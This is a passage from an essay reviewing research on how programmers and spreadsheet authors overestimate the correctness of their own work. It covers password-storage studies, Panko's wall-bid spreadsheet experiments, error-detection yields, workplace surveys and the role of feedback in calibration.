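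The participants also selected themselves. Of the 1,571 people who agreed to take part, 660 left without doing anything, and more dropped out along the way. Those who stayed were unpaid and slightly more active on GitHub than the invited developers. They were probably keener than average, and people who gave up because they knew they could not do the task had no chance to report their justified doubt.

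### Storing passwords

The developers in Acar's experiment knew that security was the point, whereas Naiakshina and colleagues studied what happens when nobody mentions it. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2017), the first of their studies, was a qualitative study of computer science students at the University of Bonn. A website should not store its users' passwords as plain text, because a thief who copies the database then has them all. It should store a *hash* of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. Before hashing, it should add a *salt*, a random value that gives two users with the same password different hashes.

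Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues report in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* that none of the students in this laboratory research stored passwords securely unless the instructions told them to. The researchers then gave a similar task to freelance developers. According to Sophos News (2019), 18 of the 43 freelancers first submitted a program that stored passwords in plain text, and the researchers had to ask them to add protection. Of those 18, 15 had not been explicitly told to store passwords securely.

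Freelancers who submitted programs that stored passwords in plain text did not necessarily believe the programs were secure. Some may have known they were insecure but thought security was somebody else's job, or an extra the client hadn't ordered. One freelancer asked whether he should store the passwords securely, then submitted a plain-text version within three hours, before anyone had answered. He had thought of the requirement but guessed wrong about what the client wanted. If an experimenter had asked him whether the program was correct, he might have said yes. Whether that answer was overconfident would depend on whether the task included security.

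Some freelancers, however, mistook encoding for encryption. Encoding rewrites data in another form without using a secret, so anyone can reverse it. Base64, a common encoding, turns "password" into "cGFzc3dvcmQ=". A developer with this misconception can reread the code many times without noticing the mistake, because the code does what he intended.

*Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) also reports that developers thought they were storing passwords correctly, but their scores on criteria developed by Naiakshina fell short of best practice. Only 38% hashed the passwords and 14% salted them. Correct storage is a lower standard than best practice, so developers who hashed but did not salt may have had a defensible opinion of their work despite scoring badly, but that opinion is harder to defend for those who didn't hash at all.

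The same study asked some developers to write a specification before the code. These developers stored passwords slightly more securely than the others (rank-biserial correlation 0.209). If one developer were picked at random from each group, the one who had written a specification would have the better score about 60% of the time, ignoring ties. Writing a specification takes little effort and may remind developers of requirements they already know. It is less able to help a developer who has never heard of salting, because they will leave it out of the specification too.

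When they had time to reflect, some developers recognised threats to the passwords they had stored, so their first judgment of the code had not used everything they knew. Bentley's programmers were in a similar position before they turned to their test cases.

### Code written with an AI assistant

All of this evidence concerns people who wrote the code themselves. In a 2022 experiment, some programmers used an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, while others did the same security tasks without one. The programmers with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure, so they were more overconfident. When Panko had people work in groups of three, by contrast, errors became much rarer but confidence hardly changed.

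That result may not hold for the assistants of 2026, which write far better code than Codex did. Greater confidence in assisted code is justified if the code has improved to match. Suppose programmers working alone make an error in 40% of programs but estimate the chance of one at 20%, and that with an assistant these figures fall to 10% and 5%. The programmers have become more confident, but the gap between their estimate and the actual error rate has shrunk from 20 points to 5. If the assistant cuts errors only to 30% and the programmers still estimate 5%, the gap grows to 25 points, although their code has improved. An experiment on current assistants would have to measure both the error rate and the programmers' estimates of it, on the same tasks, with and without the assistant.

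An author who uses an assistant also has to judge code she did not write. If she asks for "a page where users can register", she has left out password security, just as the Bonn students did. The assistant may add a salted hash anyway, which makes the program more complete than what she had in mind. Or it may follow the request literally, and she has to notice the omission. She may be equally confident in both cases unless she reads the code closely enough to see whether the passwords are protected.

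## Experiments on how many errors people find when they check

Overconfidence in a first draft would do little harm if authors found their errors by checking. Most of Bentley's programmers found a bug within half an hour of testing, but nobody knows how many more they missed. Panko could measure how well students debug their own spreadsheets because the wall problem has a known answer.

### Students who debugged their own spreadsheets

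Seventy-two business students took the wall problem home in a sealed envelope and had 45 minutes to build a spreadsheet for it. Panko found errors in 27 of the spreadsheets (38%). Few of the students thought the problem was difficult, and those who made an error rated it no harder than those who did not. None rated their spreadsheet knowledge as inadequate for the task.

The students made only 30 errors, about one per faulty spreadsheet. Panko's model solution has 25 cells, so 72 spreadsheets of that size would have 1,800 cells, and 30 errors would be a rate of 1.7%. He uses a formula to show how such a low rate can leave so many spreadsheets with errors. If each cell has a probability *c* of being wrong, independently of the others, and the result depends on *N* cells, the probability of a wrong result is 1 − (1 − *c*)^*N*. For 25 cells and a rate of 1.7%, this gives 35%, close to the 38%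 that Panko observed. But he overstates the effect when he writes that a rate of 1% over ten or twenty cells makes an error almost certain. His own formula gives a probability between 10% and 18%, and it takes about 300 cells to reach 95%.

Seventeen of the 30 errors were omissions and 13 were errors of logic. In 11 of the omissions, the student forgot that the crew has two workers. This mistake gives 24 hours of labour instead of 48 and a bid of $1,310.40 for the lava rock wall, which is $374.40 too low.

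In his 2016 review, Panko blames the wording of the problem for the many omissions. Two short sentences give the crew size, number of days and hours per day, which he thinks overloaded the students' memory. If nobody had forgotten the second worker, the share of faulty spreadsheets could have been as low as 22% (16 of 72). The wording therefore cannot explain all the errors. Experience did not clearly prevent them either. Panko reports that he and Sprague later found errors in the wall spreadsheets of 35% of undergraduates, 35% of MBA students with little experience and 24% of MBA students with at least 250 hours of experience. The last group had only 17 members, and the differences were not significant.

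In the second part of the experiment, Panko gave students 20 minutes of instruction in debugging, then returned their spreadsheets for them to debug. He did not tell them whether their spreadsheet contained an error. Of the 27 students with a faulty spreadsheet, 19 took part. Six others were in a class that did not get the chance to debug, and two were absent.

Only three of the 19 students (16%) corrected their spreadsheet. Twelve changed nothing. According to Panko, another five made changes but still had a wrong answer. These groups add up to 20 students, so one of his figures must be off by one. One student in the last group fixed one of two errors, and another began with two errors and ended with three.

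Because there were so few students, the 95% confidence interval for the share who repaired their spreadsheet is wide, from about 6% to 38%. Even at the upper end, most students with a faulty spreadsheet would fail to repair it. The 19 spreadsheets seem to have contained about 21 errors, and the students removed about four of them (19%).

No student with a correct spreadsheet changed anything during the check. If all 72 students had checked with the same success, the share of faulty spreadsheets would have fallen from 38% to 32%.

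Panko does not say which kinds of error remained after checking, but some omissions must have. The eight students who did not check made about eight errors in total, so the students who did check made at least half of the 17 omissions. They removed only about four errors of any kind.

A student could have noticed the missing worker by rereading the problem. People who write formal AI objectives seldom have a text like that to reread, and the 16% does not estimate how often they correct their own mistakes.

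### How people notice errors as they work

Allwood and Montgomery (1982), in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, had ten people think aloud while solving two statistical problems. The researchers instructed ten people to check each step in various ways before going on. The participants detected 25 of their 56 errors (45%) while solving the problems, and about half of those 25 were mistakes in computation. The checking instructions led them to eliminate nine errors.

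People who thought aloud found errors most often because a calculation had given an extreme value. This works only for errors that produce extreme values. Typing $30 instead of $3 for a cubic foot of lava rock gives a bid of more than $10,000, which a student will probably look at again. Forgetting the second worker gives a bid of $1,310, which looks as reasonable as the correct $1,685.

Many spreadsheet authors check their work by looking over the results to see whether they seem reasonable. Panko compares this to drinking whiskey for a cold, a popular remedy that does little for the illness. He still recommends looking over the results because it is simple and takes little effort, but he argues that authors should not rely on it alone.

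Allwood studied error detection further in 1984. According to Panko, people solving problems sometimes suspected an error, but only some of these suspicions led them to a correction. Many of the errors they never detected had raised no suspicion. They also paused occasionally to check their recent calculations for no particular reason, which Allwood called a "standard check". During these checks they found many errors they had not suspected, and some they had suspected earlier but failed to find.

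Allwood's observations suggest that authors should check their work routinely, not only when something feels wrong. An author who rereads only the formulas she doubts will miss any errors in the ones she trusts. Rereading all her formulas at set intervals, such as after every ten cells, gives her a chance to find them. However, Allwood did not regard routine checks as a complete solution.

His participants were worst at finding omissions. According to Panko's summary, they detected and corrected about half of their logical errors but a much smaller share of their omissions. Omissions can therefore make up a larger share of the errors left in finished work than of the errors people originally made. For example, if an author makes 20 logical errors and five omissions, then catches ten of the logical errors and one omission, omissions rise from 20% of the errors (5 of 25) to 29% (4 of 14).

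The same process may partly explain why Panko's students did so badly. They had probably caught some errors while building their spreadsheets, so those left for the last check were ones they had already overlooked at least once, and authors are worst at finding such errors.

### Searching for errors in other people's work

In many experiments on error detection, participants look for errors that the experimenter has planted in a spreadsheet or program somebody else wrote. Every participant faces the same errors, so the share they find is easy to measure, but they are not checking their own work.

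In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. He took steps to keep them from rushing. On average, students working alone found 63% of the errors, or about five of the eight, and groups found 83%, missing between one and two.

The groups found only errors that at least one member had already found alone, and one group left out an error that a member had reported. Panko therefore asks whether the group meeting is necessary. Combining the lists of three people who inspect a spreadsheet separately should give about the same result.

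If three inspectors missed errors independently of one another, they would together find 95% of the errors instead of 83%. Each missed 37%, so all three would miss only 5% (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). The difference suggests that some errors are hard for almost everyone to find. For example, suppose each inspector has a 95% chance of finding any of four easy errors and a 31% chance of finding any of four hard ones. One inspector then finds 63% on average, and three find 84%, close to Panko's 83%. A second and third reader can help a good deal with hard errors, but they tend to miss the same ones as the first.

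Galletta and colleagues had 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students search for errors planted in spreadsheets, and later repeated the test with 113 MBA students. Panko reports that the participants missed about half of the errors, and nobody in either experiment found them all. In the first experiment, experience with spreadsheets made people faster but did not help them find more errors.

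Panko's review puts the average yield, the share of errors found, at 60% across nine experiments with more than a thousand participants. Some errors are much harder to find than others. In a 2004 study by Anderson, experienced spreadsheet developers searched for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of them found each of the three hardest errors, fewer than 40% found each of the hardest seven, and more than 40% missed even the simplest errors. These limits imply an average yield of at most about 44% in this study.

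Panko reports that people who inspect programs alone find 20% to 40% of the errors, citing a 1978 experiment by Myers among others. Twenty years earlier, he had put the figure at about half, also citing Myers. By either estimate, a person checking alone misses about half of the errors or more. Professional teams typically find 60% to 80%.

These yields are much higher than the 19% that Panko's students achieved when they checked their own work. Strangers with a yield of 60% would have found about 11 of the errors in the same 19 spreadsheets if each had contained one error. Panko suggests that people may be worse at debugging their own spreadsheets than other people's. He had expected this, partly because the thinking that led an author to make an error may also prevent her from seeing it.

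But the experiments differ in other ways that could produce the same result. Galletta's participants read well-designed spreadsheets, while students often crammed a whole calculation into one cell, which made their work hard to read. More than half of the errors in the wall spreadsheets were omissions, and Panko counted no mechanical errors such as mistyped numbers. The students also had a chance to remove their most obvious errors while building, but nobody had done this for the spreadsheets with planted errors. Finally, people who join an experiment on finding errors can guess that there are some to find, but a student checking her own spreadsheet had good reason to hope there were none.

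A fairer experiment would give each faulty spreadsheet both to its author and to another student who had solved the same problem. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to authorship. The experiments with planted errors show that authorship is only part of the difficulty, because accountants who had no stake in a spreadsheet and read it in a clear layout still missed about half the errors. There is therefore little reason to expect an author to find nearly all the errors in her own spreadsheet.

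### Whether checkers know how much they have found

Panko reports that his 60 students were overconfident when they inspected the spreadsheet alone. Overconfidence makes missed errors more dangerous, because people who know they have found only a small share of the errors can keep looking or ask someone else to check.

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) measured how many program errors 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students found with three methods. In code reading, they worked out what a program does from its text. In functional testing, they ran the program on inputs chosen from the description of what it should do. In structural testing, they chose inputs so that every statement in it ran at least once.

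Basili and Selby asked participants what percentage of the faults they had detected. Of the three groups of estimates, those made after code reading were the most accurate and those made after functional testing the least. This may be because a code reader has seen the whole program and knows which parts she did not understand, while a functional tester sees only the results of the cases she tried, which reveal little about the cases she left out. The ranking does not show whether participants usually guessed too high or by how much they were wrong, so even the estimates made after code reading may still have been far off.

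Vegas, Riofrío and colleagues (2024), in *On (Mis)Perceptions of Testing Effectiveness*, asked final-year computer science students in Madrid a single, easier question: which of three methods had found them the most defects. Each student had applied code reading and two kinds of testing to three C programs of 215 to 239 lines, one method per program. Each program contained seven planted faults, except for one version that had six because of a mistake by the experimenters. The students had three weeks of training beforehand, and their course grade depended on how well they applied the methods.

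Of the 23 students who answered, 11 were wrong. A student picking a method at random would be right about a third of the time, or slightly more often if two methods tied. The 12 correct answers are more than random picking would be expected to produce, but with so few students the difference could be luck. Vegas and colleagues measured agreement between belief and fact with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They obtained 0.245, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.56.

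Students who were wrong about which method worked best for them had found, on average, 31 percentage points fewer faults with the method they named than with their best one, a difference of about two faults out of seven. If these students chose their own method in a job, they would miss faults that they were able to find. A replication by the same researchers gave similar results.

The experiment's design may exaggerate how wrong the students were. For the two kinds of testing, Vegas and colleagues scored the test cases that each student had written, but the students ran only a set that the experimenters supplied and reported the failures they saw. A student who remembered many failures from the supplied set could sincerely name that method, even though her own test cases would have revealed few. Code reading did not have this problem, because the students wrote down the faults they found.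 Agreement was also highest for code reading, at 0.395, although the confidence interval is too wide to establish a real difference between the methods.

In the replication, the students believed that a method's effectiveness depended only on how well they had applied it. Vegas and colleagues suggest that people judge what they have found by how well they think they have worked. A careful tester who believes this will overestimate how many faults a poor method has found. But the students only compared methods, so the experiment does not show what share of the faults they thought they had found. A student could correctly name the most effective method and still believe it had found all seven faults when it had found four.

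These testers and inspectors were judging searches of other people's work. The wall experiment provides some related evidence about authors, because Panko asked the students to rate their confidence in their spreadsheets after building them. The ratings did not differ significantly between students with faulty spreadsheets and students with correct ones, so a teacher could not have used them to decide who most needed to check.

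Panko compared students who had made an error with those who hadn't. Their answers differed significantly on only three of 36 questions, when about two would be expected by chance. Students with an error showed faint signs of more doubt. On average, they thought the best number of people for the job was 1.7, compared with 1.3 for the others. If they were less confident, the difference was too small for this experiment to detect.

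### How much a check should reassure an author

Suppose 100 authors each finish a spreadsheet, 80 of the spreadsheets contain an error, and a self-check repairs one faulty spreadsheet in five. The check repairs 16, and 64 remain faulty. Suppose also that the authors put the chance of an error at 30% on average before the check, and that they feel surer afterwards because they have found and fixed something. If they now say 10%, their work has improved but their judgment of it has become worse:

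| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Works with an error | 80% | 64% |
| Mean stated error probability | 30% | 10% |
| Calibration gap | 50 points | 54 points |

The check lowered the error rate by 16 points, so the authors could have lowered their estimate of it by as much without widening the gap. The confidence figures in this example are invented, although Panko's second experiment did measure a rise in confidence while students built their spreadsheets.

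Checking can fully correct only one faulty spreadsheet in five even if authors find a fairly high share of the errors. If every faulty spreadsheet contains a single error, that result means authors found 20% of the errors. But if each contains three errors, and authors have a 60% chance of finding each one, they find all three only 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). About 75 of the 80 authors with a faulty spreadsheet would then fix at least one error and feel that their check had succeeded, but 58 of those 75 would still have a faulty spreadsheet.

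The wall experiment gives a rough estimate of how likely an error is to remain after authors check their own work. If all 72 students had checked with the same results, about ten would have changed something, and about six of those would still have had a wrong answer. About 62 would have changed nothing, and 17 of them (27%) would have had an error. Students who made a change therefore had more reason to worry afterwards than those who made none, because only students with a faulty spreadsheet changed anything and most of them failed to correct it. For students who changed nothing, the chance of an error fell only from 38% to 27%. These estimates depend on the seven or eight students who made changes, so the true figures could be quite different.

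If authors checked repeatedly, and each check repaired a fifth of the spreadsheets that were still faulty, the share with an error would fall from 80% to 64% after one check, 51% after two and 41% after three, and it would take ten checks to bring it below 10%. In practice, later checks would probably repair a smaller share than the first, because the author has already missed the errors that remain. Another reader may find some of them, but several readers in turn can miss the same error, as Panko's groups of three showed.

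## Surveys, interviews and audits in organisations

People who build spreadsheets at work also seem to trust them too much, but the evidence for this is weaker than in laboratory studies. Auditors usually count errors without asking the authors how many they expected, and researchers who survey opinions usually don't check any spreadsheets.

### What people at work believe about their spreadsheets

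Davies and Ikin (1987) came closest to recording both authors' confidence and their actual errors. They examined 19 working spreadsheets from ten organisations, used for tasks such as budgets, payroll and loan calculations. Only five seemed free of errors, and four had major ones, including a mistake of seven million dollars. If the spreadsheets' authors trusted all 19, they were wrong about 14 of them. Panko cites this audit and a 1995 survey by Floyd, Walls and Marr as cases of high confidence, but gives no figure for either.

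For *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005) analysed interviews with 25 executives and 20 senior managers or analysts in government, non-profit organisations and companies. They found the interviewees mainly through personal contacts, and chose them partly because they seemed likely to be thoughtful about decisions. Among other things, they asked interviewees whether they worried about the quality of their spreadsheets and whether errors could have a significant impact.

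All but one of the 45 interviewees had come across errors in spreadsheets. Of the 44 whose answers Caulkins and colleagues could classify, 25 were strongly concerned about the consequences. The researchers had sent the interviewees the interview plan beforehand, and it began with a reminder that research had found errors in many spreadsheets.

People can accept that errors are common and still trust their own work. Several analysts told Caulkins and colleagues they were certain their spreadsheets had no errors because they had used them successfully many times. Repeated use is some evidence of correctness, but an error that gives plausible results can go unnoticed for years despite it. One large non-profit organisation relied for several years on a faulty return-on-investment worksheet, which affected contracts worth about $10 million.

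Panko's 2016 review describes a similar attitude among developers in an unpublished study. When asked whether their spreadsheet contained an error, they often said they did not see how it could, because they had spent "so much time" testing it. They always added that everyone makes mistakes. But when asked whether testing had taken 20% to 40% of their time, they typically replied that this would be crazy.

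Panko bases that range on commercial software development, citing a survey of 84 projects in which testing took 27% to 34% of the resources. An author who spends ten hours building a spreadsheet and one hour testing it may feel she has tested it thoroughly, but testing has taken only 9% of her time. Panko does not say how many developers took part in the unpublished study or whether anyone checked their spreadsheets. Their answers show how some people justify their confidence, but not how common it is or how often it is mistaken.

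The largest survey, *Comparison of Characteristics and Practices amongst Spreadsheet Users* (Baker, Powell and colleagues, 2008), collected 1,597 responses, mostly from business school graduates and people on the mailing lists of two software companies. It asked about risk to the organisation instead of errors in the respondent's own work. Overall, 55% thought spreadsheets posed a medium to high risk in their organisation. The figure was 74% among highly experienced users who worked on large, critical spreadsheets, and 30% among less experienced users with smaller and less important ones.

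Experience had evidently not made the first group think spreadsheets were safe, although their spreadsheets may have carried more risk. But a respondent who thought her colleagues' spreadsheets were dangerous and her own were sound could also have answered "high", so the survey cannot show whether people overestimated or overplaced their own work. Only about 11% of the invited graduates of one business school and under 3% of the people on the mailing lists replied, and people who already worried about spreadsheets may have been more likely to answer.

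### Whether someone would notice a serious error

Ten of the people Caulkins and colleagues interviewed used spreadsheets for important decisions but were not particularly worried about errors. A few respondents thought somebody always caught errors before a decision. A larger group accepted that some errors slipped through but thought people would notice any that mattered. They relied heavily on the "sniff test", a quick look at whether the final figures seem reasonable. They reasoned that a large error would look wrong, and that a small one would either leave the decision unchanged or do little damage.

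The weakness of this argument is that an error can be large enough to matter and still look reasonable, like the omission of the second worker in the wall problem. One analyst told Caulkins and colleagues about finding a modelling error worth several million dollars by "dumb, blind luck" on the night of a board presentation. A reference to a blank cell had removed a significant part of the analysis, yet the result had passed many sniff tests.

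Even a very large error can go unnoticed if nobody checks the result. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026), a study of reported failures, includes an erroneous A$10.5 million transfer by Crypto.com, a cryptocurrency company, that went undetected for seven months because nobody had compared the payment with the intended refund. A collection of failures cannot show how often people catch such errors in time. Executives' experience is also a poor guide, because they know only about the errors that somebody found.

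Some respondents had a better reason for not worrying. They said people make the decisions and a spreadsheet is only one of the things they consider, so an error may do little harm even if nobody notices it. People who take this view are not necessarily overconfident about the spreadsheet, since they may expect it to contain errors but think they won't matter much. The argument doesn't work when a spreadsheet's output takes effect without anyone's judgment. At one health insurance firm, a change in the units for prescription pills automatically triggered reimbursements that were too high.

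### How authors check their work

The people whom Caulkins and colleagues interviewed reported many more informal checks than systematic tests:

| Method | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Quick look at the final figures | 96% |
| Review by the author | 86% |
| Review by someone else | 73% |
| Calculating a total in two ways | 60% |
| Test cases | 13% |
| Auditing software | 7% |

The table counts everyone who mentioned a method, however rarely they used it. At least eight respondents said that important spreadsheets sometimes received less review than others. This happened when an executive worked alone on a one-off analysis, when few people had permission to see a confidential spreadsheet, or when there was too little time before the decision.

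Scientists seem to check their spreadsheets informally too. *A Pilot Study Exploring Spreadsheet Risk in Scientific Research* (AlTarawneh and Thorne, 2017) surveyed 17 people at a neuroscience research centre in Newcastle and interviewed two. When asked how they tested their spreadsheets, 40% said they revised their own work, 27% used a calculator, 20% asked a colleague to review them and 13% did no checks. The percentages fit 15 answers, so the 20% is probably three people.

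The 20% is not directly comparable with the 73% in the table. The neuroscientists' answers add up to 100%, so each person seems to have named only one method. A researcher who checked her own work and then showed it to a colleague would count only once. Caulkins and colleagues recorded every method that people mentioned. Their respondents were also often describing practice in their organisation, not just how they treated their own spreadsheets.

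People can be vague about who has checked a spreadsheet. In *Trust me — My spreadsheets are perfect*, a column about the neuroscience study, the journalist Lee Teschler (2017) recalls talking to an engineer at a car-parts supplier about a new spreadsheet that customers would use to specify parts worth millions of dollars. When Teschler asked who had verified it, the engineer replied that its author had probably done so himself.

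Testing was rarest at a water utility in Malawi, where Mkamanga and Thorne (2022), in *Exploring Spreadsheet Use and Practices in a Technologically Constrained Setting*, surveyed 71 employees. They found that 58% never tested their spreadsheets and 24% rarely did. Among the 30 who tested at all, 23 said they used common sense, 12 checked cells with a calculator, six examined formulas independently and two tried extreme cases. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the paper's text and tables are inconsistent on another question. In the text, most employees never designed a spreadsheet from scratch, but in the table most usually did.

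### Whether a lack of testing shows overconfidence

Mkamanga and Thorne conclude from the lack of testing that most of the utility's employees are overconfident about their spreadsheets. But employees who expect errors may still not test, for example because they do not know how. At the utility, 69% had received no spreadsheet training, and 55% named a shortage of local trainers as an obstacle.

AlTarawneh and Thorne infer overconfidence partly because 76% of the neuroscience researchers rated themselves as intermediate or expert, although none had certified training. But people can learn a good deal without a certificate, and nobody tested these researchers' skills. Fourteen of the 17 also recognised that spreadsheet errors could lead to wrong scientific conclusions.

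Panko suggested in 2003 that testing might be rare because authors are overconfident. In *Are We Overconfident in Our Understanding of Overconfidence?*, he later described this as the traditional explanation for why companies ignore the risk of errors, and looked for others. His main proposal is "risk blindness", meaning that people are unaware of errors when they make them. This is more a possible cause of overconfidence than an alternative to it, because people who do not notice their errors will tend to think they have made few.

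Panko also proposes an explanation for skipped testing that does not depend on overconfidence. Drawing on research by Fuller, he compares skipping tests to speeding. Drivers who speed arrive sooner and rarely have an accident, and an author who skips tests likewise finishes sooner, avoids tedious work and rarely suffers for it. She could fall into this habit even if she would admit, when asked, that her spreadsheet probably contains an error.

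Skipping a test can also be a sensible decision. Suppose that a check costs $400 in working time and has a 60% chance of finding an error if there is one, and that a harmful error costs $20,000. The expected saving from the check is the chance of an error × 0.6 × the chance that the error causes harm × $20,000. The table compares an author who correctly puts the chance of an error at 90% with one who puts it at 20%:

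| Chance that an error causes harm | Expected saving if she says 90% | Expected saving if she says 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $108 | $24 |
| 10% | $1,080 | $240 |
| 50% | $5,400 | $1,200 |

The $400 check is worth it to neither author if errors cause harm 1% of the time, and to both if they cause harm half the time. Overconfidence changes the decision only in the middle row, where the first author would check and the second would not. A researcher therefore needs to know how often errors cause harm to infer overconfidence from a lack of testing.

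The researcher also needs to know who pays for errors. If an author expects to bear only $2,000 of a $20,000 loss and checking takes her own time, her expected saving in the middle row falls to $108, even if she correctly says 90%. She may then skip the check even though it would save her employer money.

Caulkins and colleagues found evidence of several of these reasons. Some respondents argued that the risk did not justify the cost of a thorough review. One public manager cited the budget in resisting an auditor's advice to hire staff to check spreadsheets. A government analyst often had as little as half an hour to prepare a spreadsheet, and being on time mattered more than the errors that were sometimes found later. In small workplaces, some people worried that formal rules would suggest that staff were not trusted.

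Formal policies on spreadsheet quality were rare outside financial services. Most organisations without one had not weighed the costs and benefits at all. Many respondents said, in effect, "Never thought about it, but it sounds like a great idea." This is evidence against the idea that organisations skip testing because they have calculated that it isn't worthwhile. They may have overlooked the risk, or nobody may have been responsible for considering it. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* argues that many organisations have in effect relied for decades on telling people to be more careful.

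An organisation can therefore leave its spreadsheets untested even if every author has doubts. Panko acknowledges that his explanations cover only individuals, not groups or companies. Overconfidence probably contributes to the lack of testing, since developers in his unpublished study said that their own testing made an error impossible. But one cannot tell how confident people are from how little they test. The same applies to people who write formal AI objectives, though none of these studies surveyed them. An author who barely tests a reward function may believe that it is complete, or may just have run out of time.

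### Belief and error in the same spreadsheet

A direct measurement of overconfidence would compare what an author believes about a spreadsheet with what an audit finds in it. Panko lists 85 working spreadsheets that auditors and other inspectors examined intensively, and 94% of them contained errors. He reports no estimates from their authors. The calibration gap would be 76 percentage points if the authors had put the chance of an error at 18%, as his students who worked alone did, but only 14 if they had put it at 80%.

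Recent workplace research has not filled this gap. *How do you even know that stuff?* (2025), a study of how spreadsheet users share expertise, used a shortened version of the questionnaire from Baker and colleagues' survey, without the questions about managing risk. The researchers invited participants to share their screens and discuss a spreadsheet from their own work. A study of overconfidence could use the same kind of interview to ask participants how likely their spreadsheet is to contain an error, and then audit the spreadsheet.

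The audit itself would miss some errors. Panko points out that researchers could have estimated how many remained if several inspectors had examined each spreadsheet separately. The simplest version of this method uses two inspectors. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The first has found 80% of the second's errors, so if they work independently, her 12 errors should be about 80% of the total, making the total about 15. Together they have found 14, so about one remains. The estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find, as they seemed to be in Panko's inspection experiment.

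Omissions would be especially hard to count. A third of the people Caulkins and colleagues interviewed had seen errors in how a spreadsheet represented the real situation, including things it left out. An inspector cannot find such errors from the formulas alone. She also has to know the business and may need to ask the author what the spreadsheet should contain, but the author may never have thought of the missing item.

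## Why authors misjudge their own work

Vanity does not seem to be the main reason authors expect few errors in their own work, because Panko's students underestimated other people's errors almost as much as their own. Researchers have offered several explanations that depend more on what an author can see, remember or work out about errors than on vanity.

### Errors that authors never notice

Authors can remember only the errors they noticed. Panko argues that people are proud of the errors they fix and have no idea how many remain. An author can then take each correction as a sign that she checks well, although it is also a sign that she makes errors. If she usually catches about half of her errors and has corrected six, she should expect about six more to remain.

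People often feel no doubt about the errors they miss. Panko illustrates this with a puzzle from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of people immediately answer that the ball costs ten cents, and they feel as sure of this as they would of a simple subtraction. But if the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is five cents. An author who makes this kind of mistake in a formula has no reason to look at it again. Allwood's participants likewise did not suspect many of the errors they missed.

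If catching errors makes people more confident, their confidence should rise as they work. In Panko's second experiment, students estimated their probability of error before and after building two spreadsheets. The average estimate fell from 37% to 31% among students who had not been warned about errors, and from 56% to 43% among those who had. Panko takes this as support for the theory, but he does not report how many errors each student caught, so readers cannot tell whether those who caught more became more confident. Confidence may also have risen because students had feared getting stuck and did not, or because the effect of the warning wore off.

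A simulation of ship handling comes closer to showing why people become overconfident. Panko reports that Habberley, Shaddick and Taylor (1986) observed skilled watch officers consistently coming dangerously close to other vessels. When the officers avoided a collision, they became more confident in their skill.

People may also forget the errors they correct. Panko describes a study of how often drivers press the wrong pedal. The project director worried that this would happen too rarely to measure, but the team found that it happened about once an hour. Drivers presumably correct most of these slips at once and forget them. If spreadsheet and program authors do the same, they will underestimate how often they make mistakes.

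### Feedback that comes late or not at all

People can learn how far to trust their judgment by comparing it with what happens. Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, write that this works best when a person makes many similar judgments in a short time and finds out after each one whether it was right. Most people make such judgments too far apart, and the outcome is unclear or comes after they have forgotten exactly what they thought.

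Spreadsheet authors often get late and ambiguous feedback on their work, which makes it hard for them to learn whether their confidence is justified. Suppose an author forecasts next year's profit, and the actual profit is 8% lower. The cause may be a faulty formula or just a bad year, and by then she has probably forgotten how sure she was of her formulas.

Authors also hear only about the errors that somebody finds. If an author has built 50 spreadsheets and her colleagues have found errors in three, she could put the chance of an error in her next one at 6% without being vain or careless. If 35 of the 50 actually contain an error, her estimate is 64 percentage points too low.

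The best-known evidence that feedback matters comes from card games. Panko reports that Wagenaar and Keren (1986) found expert bridge players to be well calibrated, while blackjack dealers were no better calibrated at blackjack than lay people. The dealers were experienced and saw the result of every hand immediately, so prompt outcomes are evidently not enough for good calibration. Panko points out that dealers don't need to think about the result, whereas bridge players analyse each hand in detail. Bridge players must also commit to a number of tricks before play begins, so they have a prediction to compare with the outcome.

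This comparison is not a controlled experiment, so people who become experts at bridge may have been good at judging probabilities all along. Panko also cites a broader analysis by Shanteau, who found good calibration only among experts who regularly learned, in detail, how often they were wrong. But that analysis compares occupations too, and they differ in more than their feedback.

If feedback matters, programmers should be good at judging what their tests reveal about a program and worse at judging the rest. The insecure encryption programs in Acar and colleagues' experiment fit this prediction, since programmers could tell by running them that they worked, but not whether a thief could read the message.

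Even clear feedback may teach an author less than it should. Fischhoff and Slovic note that people told the answer to a question overestimate how much they would have known without it. An author who learns that she left the fringe benefits out of the wall bid may think that she would have noticed on one more reading, and so correct the spreadsheet without becoming less confident about the next one.

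### Things that authors leave out

An omission doesn't show on the screen, so an author can judge whether her work is complete only by thinking of what might be missing.

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how well people allow for missing items. They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The failure was a car that would not start. According to *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), one group of students saw a tree with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The researchers told them that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

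| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First short tree (29 students) | Second short tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
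| Share that belonged under "all other problems" | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

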